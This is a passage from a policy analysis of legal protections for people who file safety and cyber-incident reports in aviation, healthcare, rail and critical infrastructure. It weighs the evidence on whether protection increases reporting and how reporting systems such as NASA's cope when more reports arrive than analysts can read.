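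Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug. The patient's lawyer can get the medical record, which shows the dose, and can question the nurse under oath. But the lawyer cannot get the report in which the nurse told the safety organisation that two vials looked identical and the ward was short of staff. The Act does not protect original records or anything the hospital collects separately from its work for the safety organisation. In a criminal case, a judge may release the report, but only after reading it in private and finding that it contains material evidence of a crime and that this evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere.

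The Act also forbids the hospital to punish the nurse for reporting in good faith, but it does not stop the hospital from punishing her for the overdose itself.

Many states require hospitals to keep incident reports or notify the government of serious harm, and these reports can cover the same events as those made under the federal privilege. If a hospital uses one report for both purposes, a court has to decide whether the privilege covers a document that the state required anyway.

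In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the estate of a woman who died after spinal surgery sought the hospital's incident report. The Kentucky Supreme Court ruled that the privilege did not cover information that state regulations required in such a report, even if the hospital stored it in its federal patient safety system. Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the same court gave hospitals more protection. It ruled that a hospital could keep the information in its protected system, and that a judge would have no reason to review the system's contents as long as the hospital met its separate obligations to the state.

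Florida's voters went further than Kentucky's regulators in 2004, when they amended the state constitution to give patients a right to see records of "any adverse medical incident". In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that the federal Act did not override that right, and that records required by state law were not patient safety work product. The federal health department's 2016 guidance had similarly excluded documents that hospitals prepare to meet outside obligations.

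The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, then read the privilege more broadly in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024). It rejected the idea that a hospital must create a document solely for a patient safety organisation. The Florida Supreme Court does not have to follow that decision, so the outcome for a Florida hospital may depend on whether the patient sues in state or federal court, which a nurse cannot know when deciding how frank to be.

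### Europe's duty to report

EU Regulation 376/2014 makes reporting compulsory for many of the people whose reports are voluntary under American schemes. Pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and others have 72 hours to report listed events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, such as a near-collision. Their employer then has another 72 hours to pass the report to the national authority. The same people can report other events and hazards voluntarily.

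The regulation pairs this duty with just culture, the principle that people are punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations but not for honest mistakes. The standard is what is reasonable for a person's experience and training, so a controller in her first month and a supervisor with twenty years' service might be treated differently for the same mistake.

Article 16 turns the principle into rules. A state may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent violation it learned of only through a report. If it learns of the violation another way and starts disciplinary or administrative proceedings, it may not use the report against the reporter. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report. Each company must write internal just culture rules after consulting staff representatives. Staff can complain to a national body if the company breaks these rules.

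These protections do not apply to wilful misconduct. They also do not apply when someone shows a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk", together with a profound failure of professional responsibility, and the result is foreseeable damage or a serious threat to safety. The European rule therefore protects ordinary carelessness much more dependably than the American test for the NASA waiver, under which a pilot can lose protection for choosing not to check a chart.

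The largest gap is criminal law. The ban on proceedings is subject to each country's criminal code, and some codes punish negligence that endangers an aircraft even if nobody is hurt. A controller in one country may therefore be better protected than a controller in another who files the same report. The regulation calls for authorities and courts to agree in advance on how to balance justice with the need for safety information.

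### Victims of cyberattacks

Two US laws protect companies that tell the government about attacks on their computers. Under the first, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), sharing is voluntary. (The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which receives many of the reports, is also called CISA.) The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the internet address an attack came from, and the defensive measures a company uses.

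Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability*, nobody can sue a company for sharing this information as the Act prescribes, and the Act creates no duty to share. The U.S. Code's *Sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with the Federal Government* exempts the information from public-records laws and bars governments from using it to regulate a company's "lawful activities", but this bar doesn't cover unlawful activities. Prosecutors may also use the information in cases such as fraud, identity theft, espionage and theft of trade secrets.

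Congress has struggled to keep CISA 2015 in force. The law expired at the end of September 2025. In November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, advised companies to prepare for another lapse. President Trump signed the next extension on 3 February, which applied retroactively and ran to 30 September (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026).

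Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security committee, says a long-term renewal must include a provision on speech. With the renewal stalled in the Senate, the protections were due, in early December 2026, to expire within a week. Congress could again restore them retroactively, but a company that shares information during a lapse can't be sure that it will.

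The other law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), will make reporting mandatory. Organisations such as water and power companies will have to report serious attacks within 72 hours of reasonably believing that they occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. These requirements do not yet apply. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the agency missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which had been under review at the White House since 1 October 2026. As of 10 November, only federal civilian agencies had to report.

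CIRCIA's protections, set out in the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, are unusually detailed. Suppose that hackers steal customer records from a water company, which reports the attack on time. No government body may fine the company on the basis of information that it got solely from the report. The Act also blocks lawsuits over the company's reporting, but customers can still sue over the attack. In that lawsuit, they cannot obtain the report, or any draft or email that the company created solely to prepare it. They can obtain the server logs, and a memo in which an engineer warned about a weak password a year earlier.

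The government may use reported information to investigate and prosecute an offence "arising out of" the incident. Congress presumably had the hackers in mind, but the wording is not limited to them. The report itself cannot be evidence in any trial, so a prosecutor could use it as a lead but would have to prove the case from other records.

### Why a duty and a protection can coexist

A legal duty can make a company file a report, but it does little to make the report frank, because a company that fears the consequences can comply with a few guarded sentences. Protection from those consequences makes it less risky to be frank. The law can combine the duty with protection if it penalises companies for failing to report but does not use their reports to penalise them for the incident.

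CIRCIA works this way in stages. If the agency suspects that the water company has hidden an attack, it first asks for information, and the U.S. Code gives an answer to that request the same protection as a report filed on time. If the company does not answer adequately within 72 hours, it can lose that protection, because the agency can then issue a subpoena and may pass what it obtains to a regulator or the Attorney General for use in enforcement or prosecution.

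For individuals in the United States, there is also a constitutional reason to combine compulsion with protection. The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that would incriminate them, and the government can generally overcome a refusal only by promising not to use the testimony against them. Companies have no such right. The protection in CIRCIA is therefore a policy choice, since Congress could have required the water company to report without offering it any protection.

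A waiver of sanction is harder to combine with a duty to report than a use restriction is. The FAA forgives an airline's fine in exchange for information that the airline could have withheld. If the airline had to report anyway, the FAA would be forgiving the fine for information it was already owed, so its disclosure circular excludes anyone whom the regulations already require to report failures, malfunctions and defects, such as the makers of aircraft parts. The European regulation does forgive honest mistakes revealed by compulsory reports. This makes sense for near misses, because an authority can rarely prove that a pilot failed to report something nobody else saw, and so relies on pilots' willingness to report.

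The conflicts arise mostly when one document has to serve two purposes. In the hospital cases, the state wanted a record for accountability, and the hospital wanted to keep the same record private for learning. CIRCIA creates a similar problem because its bar on regulatory use no longer applies if a regulator expressly lets companies meet the regulator's own reporting rule by filing with the cyber agency. According to Mascellino, many comments on the proposed rule asked for closer alignment with other federal reporting rules. A single form for every regulator would save companies work, but they could lose this protection.

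Keeping two documents avoids most of this. A short factual report can go to the state and stay available to courts, while a separate analysis of the causes stays protected. *Clouse* and CIRCIA both come close to this arrangement. It means more paperwork, and people who have been harmed may never see the best analysis of what caused the harm. But they keep the facts they need to bring a claim, and a frank analysis might not exist without protection.

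### The five schemes compared

In the table, "the report" means the document the reporter files. Every scheme allows at least some action based on other evidence.

| Scheme | Penalty from a regulator | Dismissal | Civil suit | Prosecution | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA voluntary disclosure (companies) | None if the FAA accepts the report; a rejected report can be evidence | No protection for staff | No bar on suits | No protection | FAA withholds the report from the public |
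| ASAP (airline staff) | None if the committee accepts the report | Employer cannot use an accepted report, but can use its own evidence | Courts disagree on whether the report is privileged | No protection; FAA may refer "Big Five" reports to the police | FAA can withhold the report |
| Patient Safety Act (hospitals and their staff) | Regulators cannot demand the report, but can use other records | Hospital cannot punish good-faith reporting, but can punish the error | Patients cannot obtain the report, but can obtain medical records; disputed where state law requires the same document | Judge can release the report in narrow circumstances | Report is confidential, with fines for leaks |
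| EU Regulation 376/2014 (aviation staff) | None for an inadvertent violation known only from the report | Employer cannot act on the report, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Authorities and employers cannot use the report to assign liability, but suits can proceed | National criminal law still applies | Authorities keep names confidential |
| CISA 2015 and CIRCIA (companies) | Regulators cannot base enforcement on the report, with exceptions | No protection for staff | No suit over reporting itself; under CIRCIA, the report cannot be evidence | Government can use the information to prosecute some offences | Exempt from public-records laws; under CIRCIA, the agency hides the victim's name when it shares information |

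## Does protection bring in more reports, and do more reports make a field safer?

The schemes described so far are based on the assumptions that people will report more if reporting is less dangerous for them, and that their reports will help prevent accidents. The first assumption has fairly good support, though in most historical cases several things changed at once. The second is much harder to test.

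### The FAA before NASA

The FAA tried twice to collect reports itself. From 1968 to 1971 it ran a scheme for reporting near misses between aircraft, which gave reporters immunity at first but revoked it after about a year. Eisenbraun (1980) writes in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that reports then fell dramatically, and that the FAA gave up the scheme because so few were coming in. The account gives no counts and relies on congressional testimony from people who were then defending immunity. Many people in aviation also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out the near-miss data they supplied, which gave them another reason to stop reporting.

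The FAA began its next programme in April 1975, after the crash near Dulles, and handed it to NASA a year later. The number of reports then rose about tenfold. (Connell's statement that the FAA got no reports at all in six months is hard to square with a tenfold rise, but on either account it got very few.)

Eisenbraun took this increase as apparent confirmation that immunity was critical. But the FAA had already offered to waive penalties in its 1975 circular, so the waiver alone can't explain the increase. The change in 1976 was mainly in who received the reports. The main pilots' and controllers' organisations also agreed to recommend the system to their members, after the FAA agreed to keep the names of airlines and aircraft models out of the database. The comparison is therefore better evidence for an independent receiver than for the waiver.

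### What the FAA withdrew in 1979

NASA's system began with a much more generous waiver than it has now. One report protected everyone involved in the event, and the FAA dropped its case once it learned that somebody had filed. The designers had expected about 2,000 reports a year and got more than 5,000.

In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end the waiver but keep reports confidential. He said the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. He also complained that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that about 28 per cent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA in time. After a hearing, Bond settled for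 a narrower waiver.

| | 1976 to 1979 | After the 1979 change |
|---|---|---|
| Whom a report protects | Everyone involved in the event | Only the person who filed it |
| What the FAA does about the violation | Drops the case | Investigates, may find a violation, and waives the penalty |
| Earlier violations | No bar | Anyone found in violation since the programme began in 1975 gets no waiver |
| Who must show that a report exists | The FAA asks NASA | The reporter |
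| Deadline | 5 days, or 15 if the reporter notifies NASA within 5 | 10 days |
| Ban on using the report as evidence | In the agreement with NASA | In federal regulations |

Eisenbraun, writing the following year, gave no count of reports after the change. He expected that the total might hold up but mean something different, because a co-pilot could no longer rely on the captain's report. Two people might now report an event that only one would have reported before.

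The reporting system still grew in the long run after the waiver was narrowed in 1979, and NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. This growth is little evidence about the effect of the 1979 change, because air traffic has also grown and the rules have changed again since then. The 1979 change also did not test the effect of removing protection, because the ban on using reports as evidence became stronger at the same time as the waiver became weaker.

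### Denmark's reform

In 1997 Denmark's freedom-of-information law forced its aviation authority to reveal the contents of its safety reports. By 1998 the authority was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the authority's directors (Christensen, 2007). This is some of the clearest evidence that disclosing reports discourages people from filing them, although it covers only one small country.

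The Danish parliament responded by unanimously passing a new law in 2001. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), anyone who reports an incident within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline for it, unless it involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. It is an offence for an official to reveal a report, or for a pilot or controller to fail to report an incident.

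Reports about flight operations then rose by more than 75 per cent, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The authority also began to receive many air traffic reports about events that people had not reported before. In 2002 these made up about 24 per cent of the 3,617 reports, or roughly 870. The yearly total stayed close to that level up to 2007, averaging about 3,700.

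Immunity may not account for the whole increase, because reporting became compulsory on the same day, with a fine for not reporting, and the figures don't show how much each change contributed. The starting point was also unusually low. If reporting was still near its 1998 level when the law changed, a 75 per cent increase would have returned it to only about seven-eighths of the 1996 level. So for flight reports, the reform may have done little more than repair the damage from 1997. The air traffic reports are better evidence of new reporting.

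### Why a count of reports is not a rate of incidents

These figures show how often people reported, and it is tempting to read them as showing how dangerous flying was. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = incidents × share of incidents that anyone reports × average number of reports for each of those incidents

Suppose pilots make 1,000 runway mistakes in a year, and 100 of them produce one report each. The authority then promises immunity and runs a safety campaign. The next year pilots make 700 mistakes, and 210 produce one report each. Reports have more than doubled, while mistakes have fallen by 30 per cent.

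In autumn 2002 the Danish aviation authority ran a campaign about runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway without permission. Christensen's figures for Danish private aviation show 23 reported incursions in 2002, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. Reports probably jumped in 2003 because pilots had just heard about the problem. The later fall is more likely to reflect a real drop in incursions, because the authority continued to focus on the campaign and total reporting stayed roughly steady, but pilots may also have grown tired of reporting them.

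The number of reports a system receives also changes when people can report elsewhere. Air traffic controllers sent 44.5 per cent of the first 14,000 or so reports to NASA's system. In February 2026 they sent 266 out of 8,846, or 3 per cent. Controllers now have a separate reporting programme, so the fall does not mean they have stopped seeing danger.

The number of reports shows roughly how often incidents happen only when people report nearly all of them. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Bird strikes often leave a mark on the aircraft and are rarely the pilot's fault. Pilots are probably less likely to report misreading a chart, which leaves no mark and may be their fault.

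### What aviation reports have changed

The most direct evidence that reports improve safety comes from cases where a report led someone to fix a specific problem. On a moonless night in the late 1970s, a controller at Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet and later gave him a heading to fly. The pilot, worried about the mountains, asked for the minimum safe altitude at least three times before he learned that it was 4,800 feet. He landed safely and reported the incident. NASA already had a similar report from another pilot, so it alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure. The danger resembled the one near Dulles, but this time the regulator acted on the warning.

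Eisenbraun lists other fixes from those years, including corrected charts and the resurfacing of a runway that had been slick in wet weather. NASA says the reports also contributed to larger changes, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical parts of a flight. NASA has sent out more than 8,150 safety alerts in 50 years. But people can fail to act on warnings, as they did before an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025.

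Some of these fixes might have happened without the reports. Bond told Congress that the FAA's regional directors all thought the system had given them no significant, useful information they did not already have. He was trying to cut the waiver at the time, and the Las Vegas case suggests he was wrong at least once. But the FAA had other sources, and nobody has established how many of the problems it would have missed without the reporting system.

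The evidence does not support the stronger claim, sometimes made, that ASRS is responsible for the fall in deaths from air crashes since the 1970s. NASA's own anniversary account calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". The system opened to the whole country at once, so there was no similar group of pilots outside it for comparison. Other improvements arrived at about the same time. In response to the Dulles crash, for instance, the FAA also required airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when they are about to fly into the ground.

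Technology and training don't deserve all the credit either. NASA says its reports helped bring about collision-warning equipment and crew resource management, which trains crews to share work and question one another. If so, the reports deserve some of the credit for the lives those improvements saved, though no one knows how much.

### A better test on the railroads

American railroads provide better evidence, because some joined a reporting system and others did not. The Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) began as a pilot in 2007 and copies much of ASRS. A railroad worker who makes or sees a mistake reports it to NASA, which removes identifying details and passes the account to a peer review team at the worker's railroad. The team, made up of managers, union representatives and a Federal Railroad Administration inspector, looks for causes and proposes fixes.

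Under C3RS, the employer also promises not to discipline the reporter, which fills one large gap in the protection that ASRS gives. CBS News lists some of the conditions on this promise: nobody was hurt, no hazardous material escaped and the worker did not wilfully break the law.

*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed the first four sites for five years each. Two belonged to freight railroads and two to passenger railroads.

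| Site | Change in derailments | What the evaluators compared | Workers willing to report, start to end | After the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (freight) | Down 41% (human error only) | Before and after the fixes began, with a second site as a control | About 50% to 83% | Left |
| 2 (passenger) | Down 30% (caused by damaged switches) | Months of low and high use of C3RS | About 50% to 83% | Stayed |
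| 3 (passenger) | Down 20%, not statistically significant | Before and after C3RS began | No data | Stayed |
| 4 (freight) | No significant improvement | Before and after C3RS began | 82% to 62% | Left |

Site 1 had the strongest result. Its derailments from human error fell from 4.85 to 2.87 per 100,000 cars moved, while the rate at another site on the same railroad went from 2.15 to 2.35, a change small enough to be chance. But Site 1 started with more than twice the rate of its comparison site, so it had more room to improve, and part of the fall may have been a return to normal after some bad years. Another safety programme was also running at Site 1 for part of the time.

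The result from Site 2 needs more caution. The evaluators counted a month as "high use" if anyone had reported a run-through switch, which is a track switch damaged by a train passing through it when it was set the wrong way. They chose this definition because staff had told them that such reports prevented derailments. The analysis adjusted for snowfall, but months with a report may have differed from other months in ways that nobody measured.

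The staff's explanation is still convincing. Crews who damaged a switch used to try to repair it themselves to avoid punishment. They sometimes did it badly, and the next train derailed. Once C3RS protected them, they told a manager, who sent someone qualified to fix it. In these cases, protection made the railway safer within hours, before any analyst had read a report.

It also made the records look worse. At Site 1, recorded incidents in the category made up mainly of run-through switches rose from 0.3 to 2.8 a month, while derailments fell. At Site 2, the increase gave some people a bad impression of C3RS, and its supporters had to explain that they were now hearing about damage that crews used to hide.

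Events at Site 4 suggest that a promise of protection can fail if people see it broken. Disputes arose there over the terms, and some reporters were disciplined, which reduced trust. Yet when the evaluators asked workers there why they would not report, 55 per cent said it was too much bother and only 29 per cent said they feared punishment, so better protection would not have persuaded all of them to report.

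A later evaluation, *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024), found less evidence of a safety benefit. Railroads in C3RS had lower accident rates than those outside it in some cases, but not consistently over time, and the comparison could not account for other safety measures. Only one of the railroads studied formally tracked whether its fixes had worked. The number of reports did not show whether safety had improved either. It fell by 64 per cent from 2019 to 2020, when the pandemic cut train services and many experienced staff left.

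### Why most railroads stayed out

By August 2022, only 23 of nearly 800 US railroads had joined C3RS, according to *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. About 77 per cent of eligible employees worked for railroads outside the system. Railroads that had not joined told GAO that they had similar systems of their own or doubted that C3RS was confidential.

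Good results did not guarantee that a railroad would stay in the reporting system. Site 1 had the largest fall in derailments but left because it feared that NASA's national database would expose the railroad and its employees. Site 4 wanted to protect a worker only if the whole crew reported, and the national unions refused. Wei and Heim say railroads left because they found the system ineffective, which may explain Site 4's departure but does not explain Site 1's.

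In March 2023, a month after a freight train carrying chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, all the largest freight railroads promised to join a safety hotline. In August, the head of the Federal Railroad Administration was still writing to urge their chief executives to join, according to Fortune's *Railroad giants slam the brakes on safety hotline* (2023).

The main dispute was about "known events", violations the employer has already discovered by other means. In Railway Age's *AAR*, the head of the freight railroads' trade association objects that a worker could repeatedly report such events just to escape discipline. The Rail Passengers Association, which took part in the negotiations, replied that the railroads never produced an example of a repeat offender who had done this.

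Bond had made nearly the same objection in 1979, and aviation responded by limiting repeat use of the waiver rather than abolishing it. A similar limit might suit the railroads. They have some reason for concern, since Ranney and colleagues warned that an unusually high number of reports can mean that workers are using the system mainly to avoid discipline. But excluding every event that managers already know about could discourage a crew that has just damaged a switch from reporting it, if they suspect that a manager has found out.

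The parties did not settle the question. According to BLET, a union of locomotive engineers, the Federal Railroad Administration later closed the working group that was considering C3RS for the whole industry, when 30 passenger and short-line railroads were taking part in C3RS. Some large freight railroads have tried it on a small scale. For example, the agency's *Participating Railroads* page lists a pilot at Norfolk Southern.

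The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers one such pilot, for engineers and conductors at three terminals of a large, unnamed freight railroad. The workers had a formal promise of protection but did not much trust it. The railroad had ended earlier safety schemes after a year, and this pilot was due to last 12 months (later extended to about 18). Reporting varied between the terminals, and many reports lacked detail. One terminal's team corrected some outdated terminology locally. The team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem but did not recommend the change to them, much as the 1974 warning about Dulles had stayed inside one airline.

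### Reporting laws and identity theft

Aniket Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (2023), the study of data-breach laws mentioned at the start of this report, has a stronger design than any of these evaluations. American states passed their laws at different times, and only some required companies to notify a state regulator as well as their customers. Kesari used identity-theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission since 2000. He compared each state that changed its law with a weighted mix of other states, chosen to match that state's trend in complaints before the change. This method, called synthetic control, estimates what would have happened without the law.

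The 10 per cent fall in complaints came from the duty to notify a regulator, while the basic duty to tell customers had only a small effect. Laws that did not exempt low-risk breaches increased complaints by about 4 per cent, which is a reason not to require reports of everything.

Kesari measured harm through consumers' complaints instead of counting companies' reports, so a change in companies' willingness to report could not produce the result by itself. But consumers' willingness to complain can also change. A customer who receives a notice may look harder for signs of identity theft and be more likely to complain. This could hide some of a law's benefit and might account for part of the 4 per cent increase.

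The result does not show that protecting reporters works, because these laws rely on mandatory reporting. It also may not show that anyone learned from the reports, since companies may just have become more careful.

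## What happens when more reports arrive than analysts can read?

NASA's aviation reporting system received about 400 reports a month when it began. The average was 8,841 in 2023, and NASA said in April 2026 that the monthly total now generally exceeds 10,000. The budget has hardly changed. An older estimate of $100 per report for 30,000 reports a year comes to $3 million. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to renew its permission to collect the forms, also puts the annual processing cost at about $3 million, but for some 126,000 reports. That is about $24 per report, and less after adjusting for inflation.

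### How NASA chooses what to analyse

The two analysts who read each report pick only some for full analysis. An analyst codes those reports in detail for the public database, and a colleague checks the record. NASA keeps only a few data fields from the rest. In 2012 those fields did not include the narrative, so NASA did not keep what most reporters had written.

Linda Connell told Wisconsin Watch (2011) that 20 per cent of reports got full treatment, which is the best-known figure. She had about ten part-time experts and said that funding had been flat since 1997. *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) gave what appears to be a lower estimate for 2008 to 2011, 13 per cent of all reports and 22 per cent of those from air traffic controllers. NASA's briefing with data to the end of 2023 describes how reports are selected but gives no percentage. The 13 per cent amounted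 to about 7,000 reports a year. If NASA still codes that many, the share is now below 7 per cent, though electronic filing may have made the analysts faster.

Analysts fully processed every report they coded as a near collision in the air, a loss of control, a critical equipment problem, a severe conflict on the ground or a flight towards terrain. By 2021 they were also fully processing every report about hazardous materials, drones or COVID-19, all subjects of special studies they were doing for the FAA. COVID-19 alone accounted for 2,270 reports. Unless the FAA paid for extra staff, these studies left analysts less time for other subjects.

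The time limit for the first reading has grown, which suggests some strain. Rosenkrans gives a limit of three days and a typical time of 1.14 days in 2012. Becky Hooey, who directed the system in 2021, gave the limit as three days in an April talk, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, and as three to five days in an October one, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*. The 2023 briefing gives it as five working days. These are mostly stated limits rather than measured times, so the real delay may have grown by less.

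### Fewer alerts from each report

When analysts see a fixable hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an account of the system's first quarter of operation from April 1976, records 130 alerts from 1,464 reports. In February 2026, NASA issued 36 alerts and received 8,846 reports.

| Period | Reports a month | Alerts a month | Reports for each alert |
|---|---|---|---|
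| First quarter of operation, 1976 | 488 | 43 | 11 |
| 2014 to 2023 | 7,736 | 13 | 597 |
| February 2026 | 8,846 | 36 | 246 |

Overloaded analysts may be missing hazards, but that explanation fits the table only partly, because the yield has improved since the previous decade even as intake kept rising. February 2026 could have been an unusually good month, but NASA's running totals imply about 26 alerts a month since the end of 2023, double the average for the ten years before that.

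The reports have also changed. Airlines now forward about 107,000 of the 126,000 reports, which airline staff first file with their company's own programme. By the time NASA reads one of these, the airline may already have warned the airport or corrected the chart. Many other reports describe a pilot's own slip, such as a missed altitude, so there is nobody to alert. A confusing taxiway sign at a busy airport might lead to thirty reports but require only one alert.

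In 1976, moreover, few people had ever collected such reports, so the first batch probably included a backlog of old faults. The supply of wrong charts and unlit towers depends on how many charts and towers there are, and it doesn't grow because more pilots fill in forms. (The definition may have shifted too. NASA's alert messages now include less urgent "For Your Information" notices, so a count of urgent alerts alone would show a steeper fall.)

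Forwarded reports and repeated hazards probably explain much of the change, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. One test would be to give a second team a random sample of the reports analysts passed over and count the hazards it finds.

The number of alerts is a poor measure of success, although system officials called it "one benchmark" in General Aviation News' *More than 100,000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023). The 1976 account also recorded 108 responses to the 130 alerts and action being taken on 70. For recent years, NASA gives examples instead of such counts, such as Los Angeles airport's decision to repaint and enlarge a marking that pilots could misread in bad weather.

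### How many analysts would it take?

In 2023 the system received 408 reports each working day. The time needed to deal with them is:

analyst hours a day = reports a day × (2 × minutes to screen + share fully coded × minutes to code) ÷ 60

This estimate assumes that each of the two readers spends 5 minutes on a report, full coding takes an hour, and a full-time analyst does 6 hours of this work a day. If analysts code 13 per cent of reports, screening takes 68 hours a day and coding takes 53. The total of 121 hours would require about 20 analysts.

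NASA's filing gives $2.84 million a year for labour, which would be about $142,000 for each of the 20 analysts, including overheads. That is plausible, so the assumptions can't be wildly wrong, but the number of analysts needed depends heavily on screening time. If screening takes 2 minutes instead of 5, the system needs 13 analysts, and if it takes 10 minutes, it needs 32.

Now suppose that intake grows tenfold, to 4,080 reports a day.

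| Response | Analysts needed | Cost of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the same procedure | 202 | About $29 million a year in labour |
| Two people read everything, but code only 53 a day as now | 122 | The share fully coded falls to 1.3 per cent |
| One person reads each report, and the team codes 53 a day | 66 | No second opinion |
| Software sets aside 80 per cent, two people read the rest, and the team codes 53 a day | 32 | Nobody reads 3,264 reports a day |

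Even if analysts fully coded fewer reports, screening alone would occupy 113 people. With only modest extra money, a system in this position has to leave most reports unread by any human and decide which ones those will be.

### Sampling and merging

The simplest way to choose which reports to read is to sample them at random. If analysts coded one report in eight at random, they could multiply their counts by eight to get a fair estimate of how often pilots report each kind of problem. This wouldn't work with the reports NASA selects, because its analysts deliberately choose the most serious ones. But random sampling is bad at finding rare hazards. If only three reports a year mention a particular fault, a 13 per cent random sample has about a one in three chance of including any of them.

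NASA prefers to select reports by judgement because of what it wants them for. Hooey quotes Charlie Billings, who helped design the system, as saying that its usefulness lies in careful study of the narratives rather than in counting events. Adding a small random sample to the chosen reports would allow some counting alongside the careful study, and would also show what the screeners tend to pass over.

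Merging reports of the same event spares NASA's analysts from coding it twice, but somebody still has to read both reports to see that they match. *The record is part of the task* (2026), a study of software that classifies safety reports, used a set of 89,194 public NASA records, of which 7,637 included a second reporter's account. Second accounts can be useful. According to research cited by Wei and Heim, air traffic staff added information to 7 per cent of the reports in the FAA's wildlife-strike database after other people had filed them.

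Merging too many reports can hide a recurring problem. If ten pilots misread the same chart on ten different days, those are ten incidents, and the repetition is the best evidence that the chart is at fault. Some commercial software leaves the decision to merge reports to a person. AIN (2026), an aviation news service, describes a product that flags possible duplicates for an airline's safety officer, who can consolidate the two reports, link them while keeping both on record, or dismiss the match.

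### The FDA's summary reports

Another way to save work is to ask for totals instead of individual reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, receives more than two million reports about them a year. Manufacturers normally had to report each serious injury or malfunction separately, and the FDA put those reports in a public database called MAUDE. But for about two decades, it let the makers of about 100 kinds of device send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead.

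It was sensible for the FDA to accept summaries of well-understood failures, because it learns little from the five-thousandth report of one, and a reviewer who doesn't have to open that report can read something new. But the summaries did not go into the public database. Christina Jewett wrote in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (Kaiser Health News, 2019) that companies openly reported 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while the summaries held nearly 10,000 malfunctions.

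Surgeon Douglas Kwazneski saw a stapler lock up during an appendix operation. He searched the public database and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and published the old summaries, which covered 5.7 million incidents. Its replacement accepts summaries only for malfunctions and makes them public. This fixes the worst fault, the hidden totals, which summarising never required. Summaries can still hide new defects, because a company must decide that a failure is familiar before adding it to the count, and it will count a new defect with an old one if both produce the same symptom. A sudden jump in the total might reveal the new defect, but only if somebody is watching the totals.

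### Software that sorts reports

Researchers have tried for years to automate some of this reading. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) reviews earlier programs that group reports by theme, predict how badly people were hurt or identify types of pilot error. *Utilizing AI for Aviation Post-Accident Analysis Classification* (2025) makes the usual case for such programs, that manual sorting is slow, subjective and limited by how much people can read. Software could at least read every report, and the reports are short, with a median narrative of 178 tokens (perhaps 130 words) in the data used by *The record is part of the task*.

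Good test results on that dataset may not carry over to the new reports NASA receives. The dataset's records come from the public database, so, unlike with new reports, analysts had already selected them and edited their narratives. Nearly every record also includes a short synopsis, which new reports lack, written by the same analyst who assigned the category that the software is supposed to predict.

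The proportions also differ. To test whether software could recognise problems with aircraft, the researchers used 44,597 such reports and an equal number of others, but far fewer than half of real reports need urgent attention. If a program caught 90 per cent of the reports that deserve an alert and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the rest, 90 per cent of its flags would be right on a balanced test. In February 2026, if each of NASA's 36 alerts had come from a single report, the same program would have flagged about 32 of those reports and 881 others, so only 3.5 per cent of its flags would have been right.

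An analyst who opens 27 useless reports for every useful one will probably start to skim. This is alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each warning because there are too many. A better program would help, but even with a false-flag rate of 1 per cent, the useless flags would outnumber the useful ones by nearly three to one. A stricter program raises fewer false flags but misses more of the cases it should flag.

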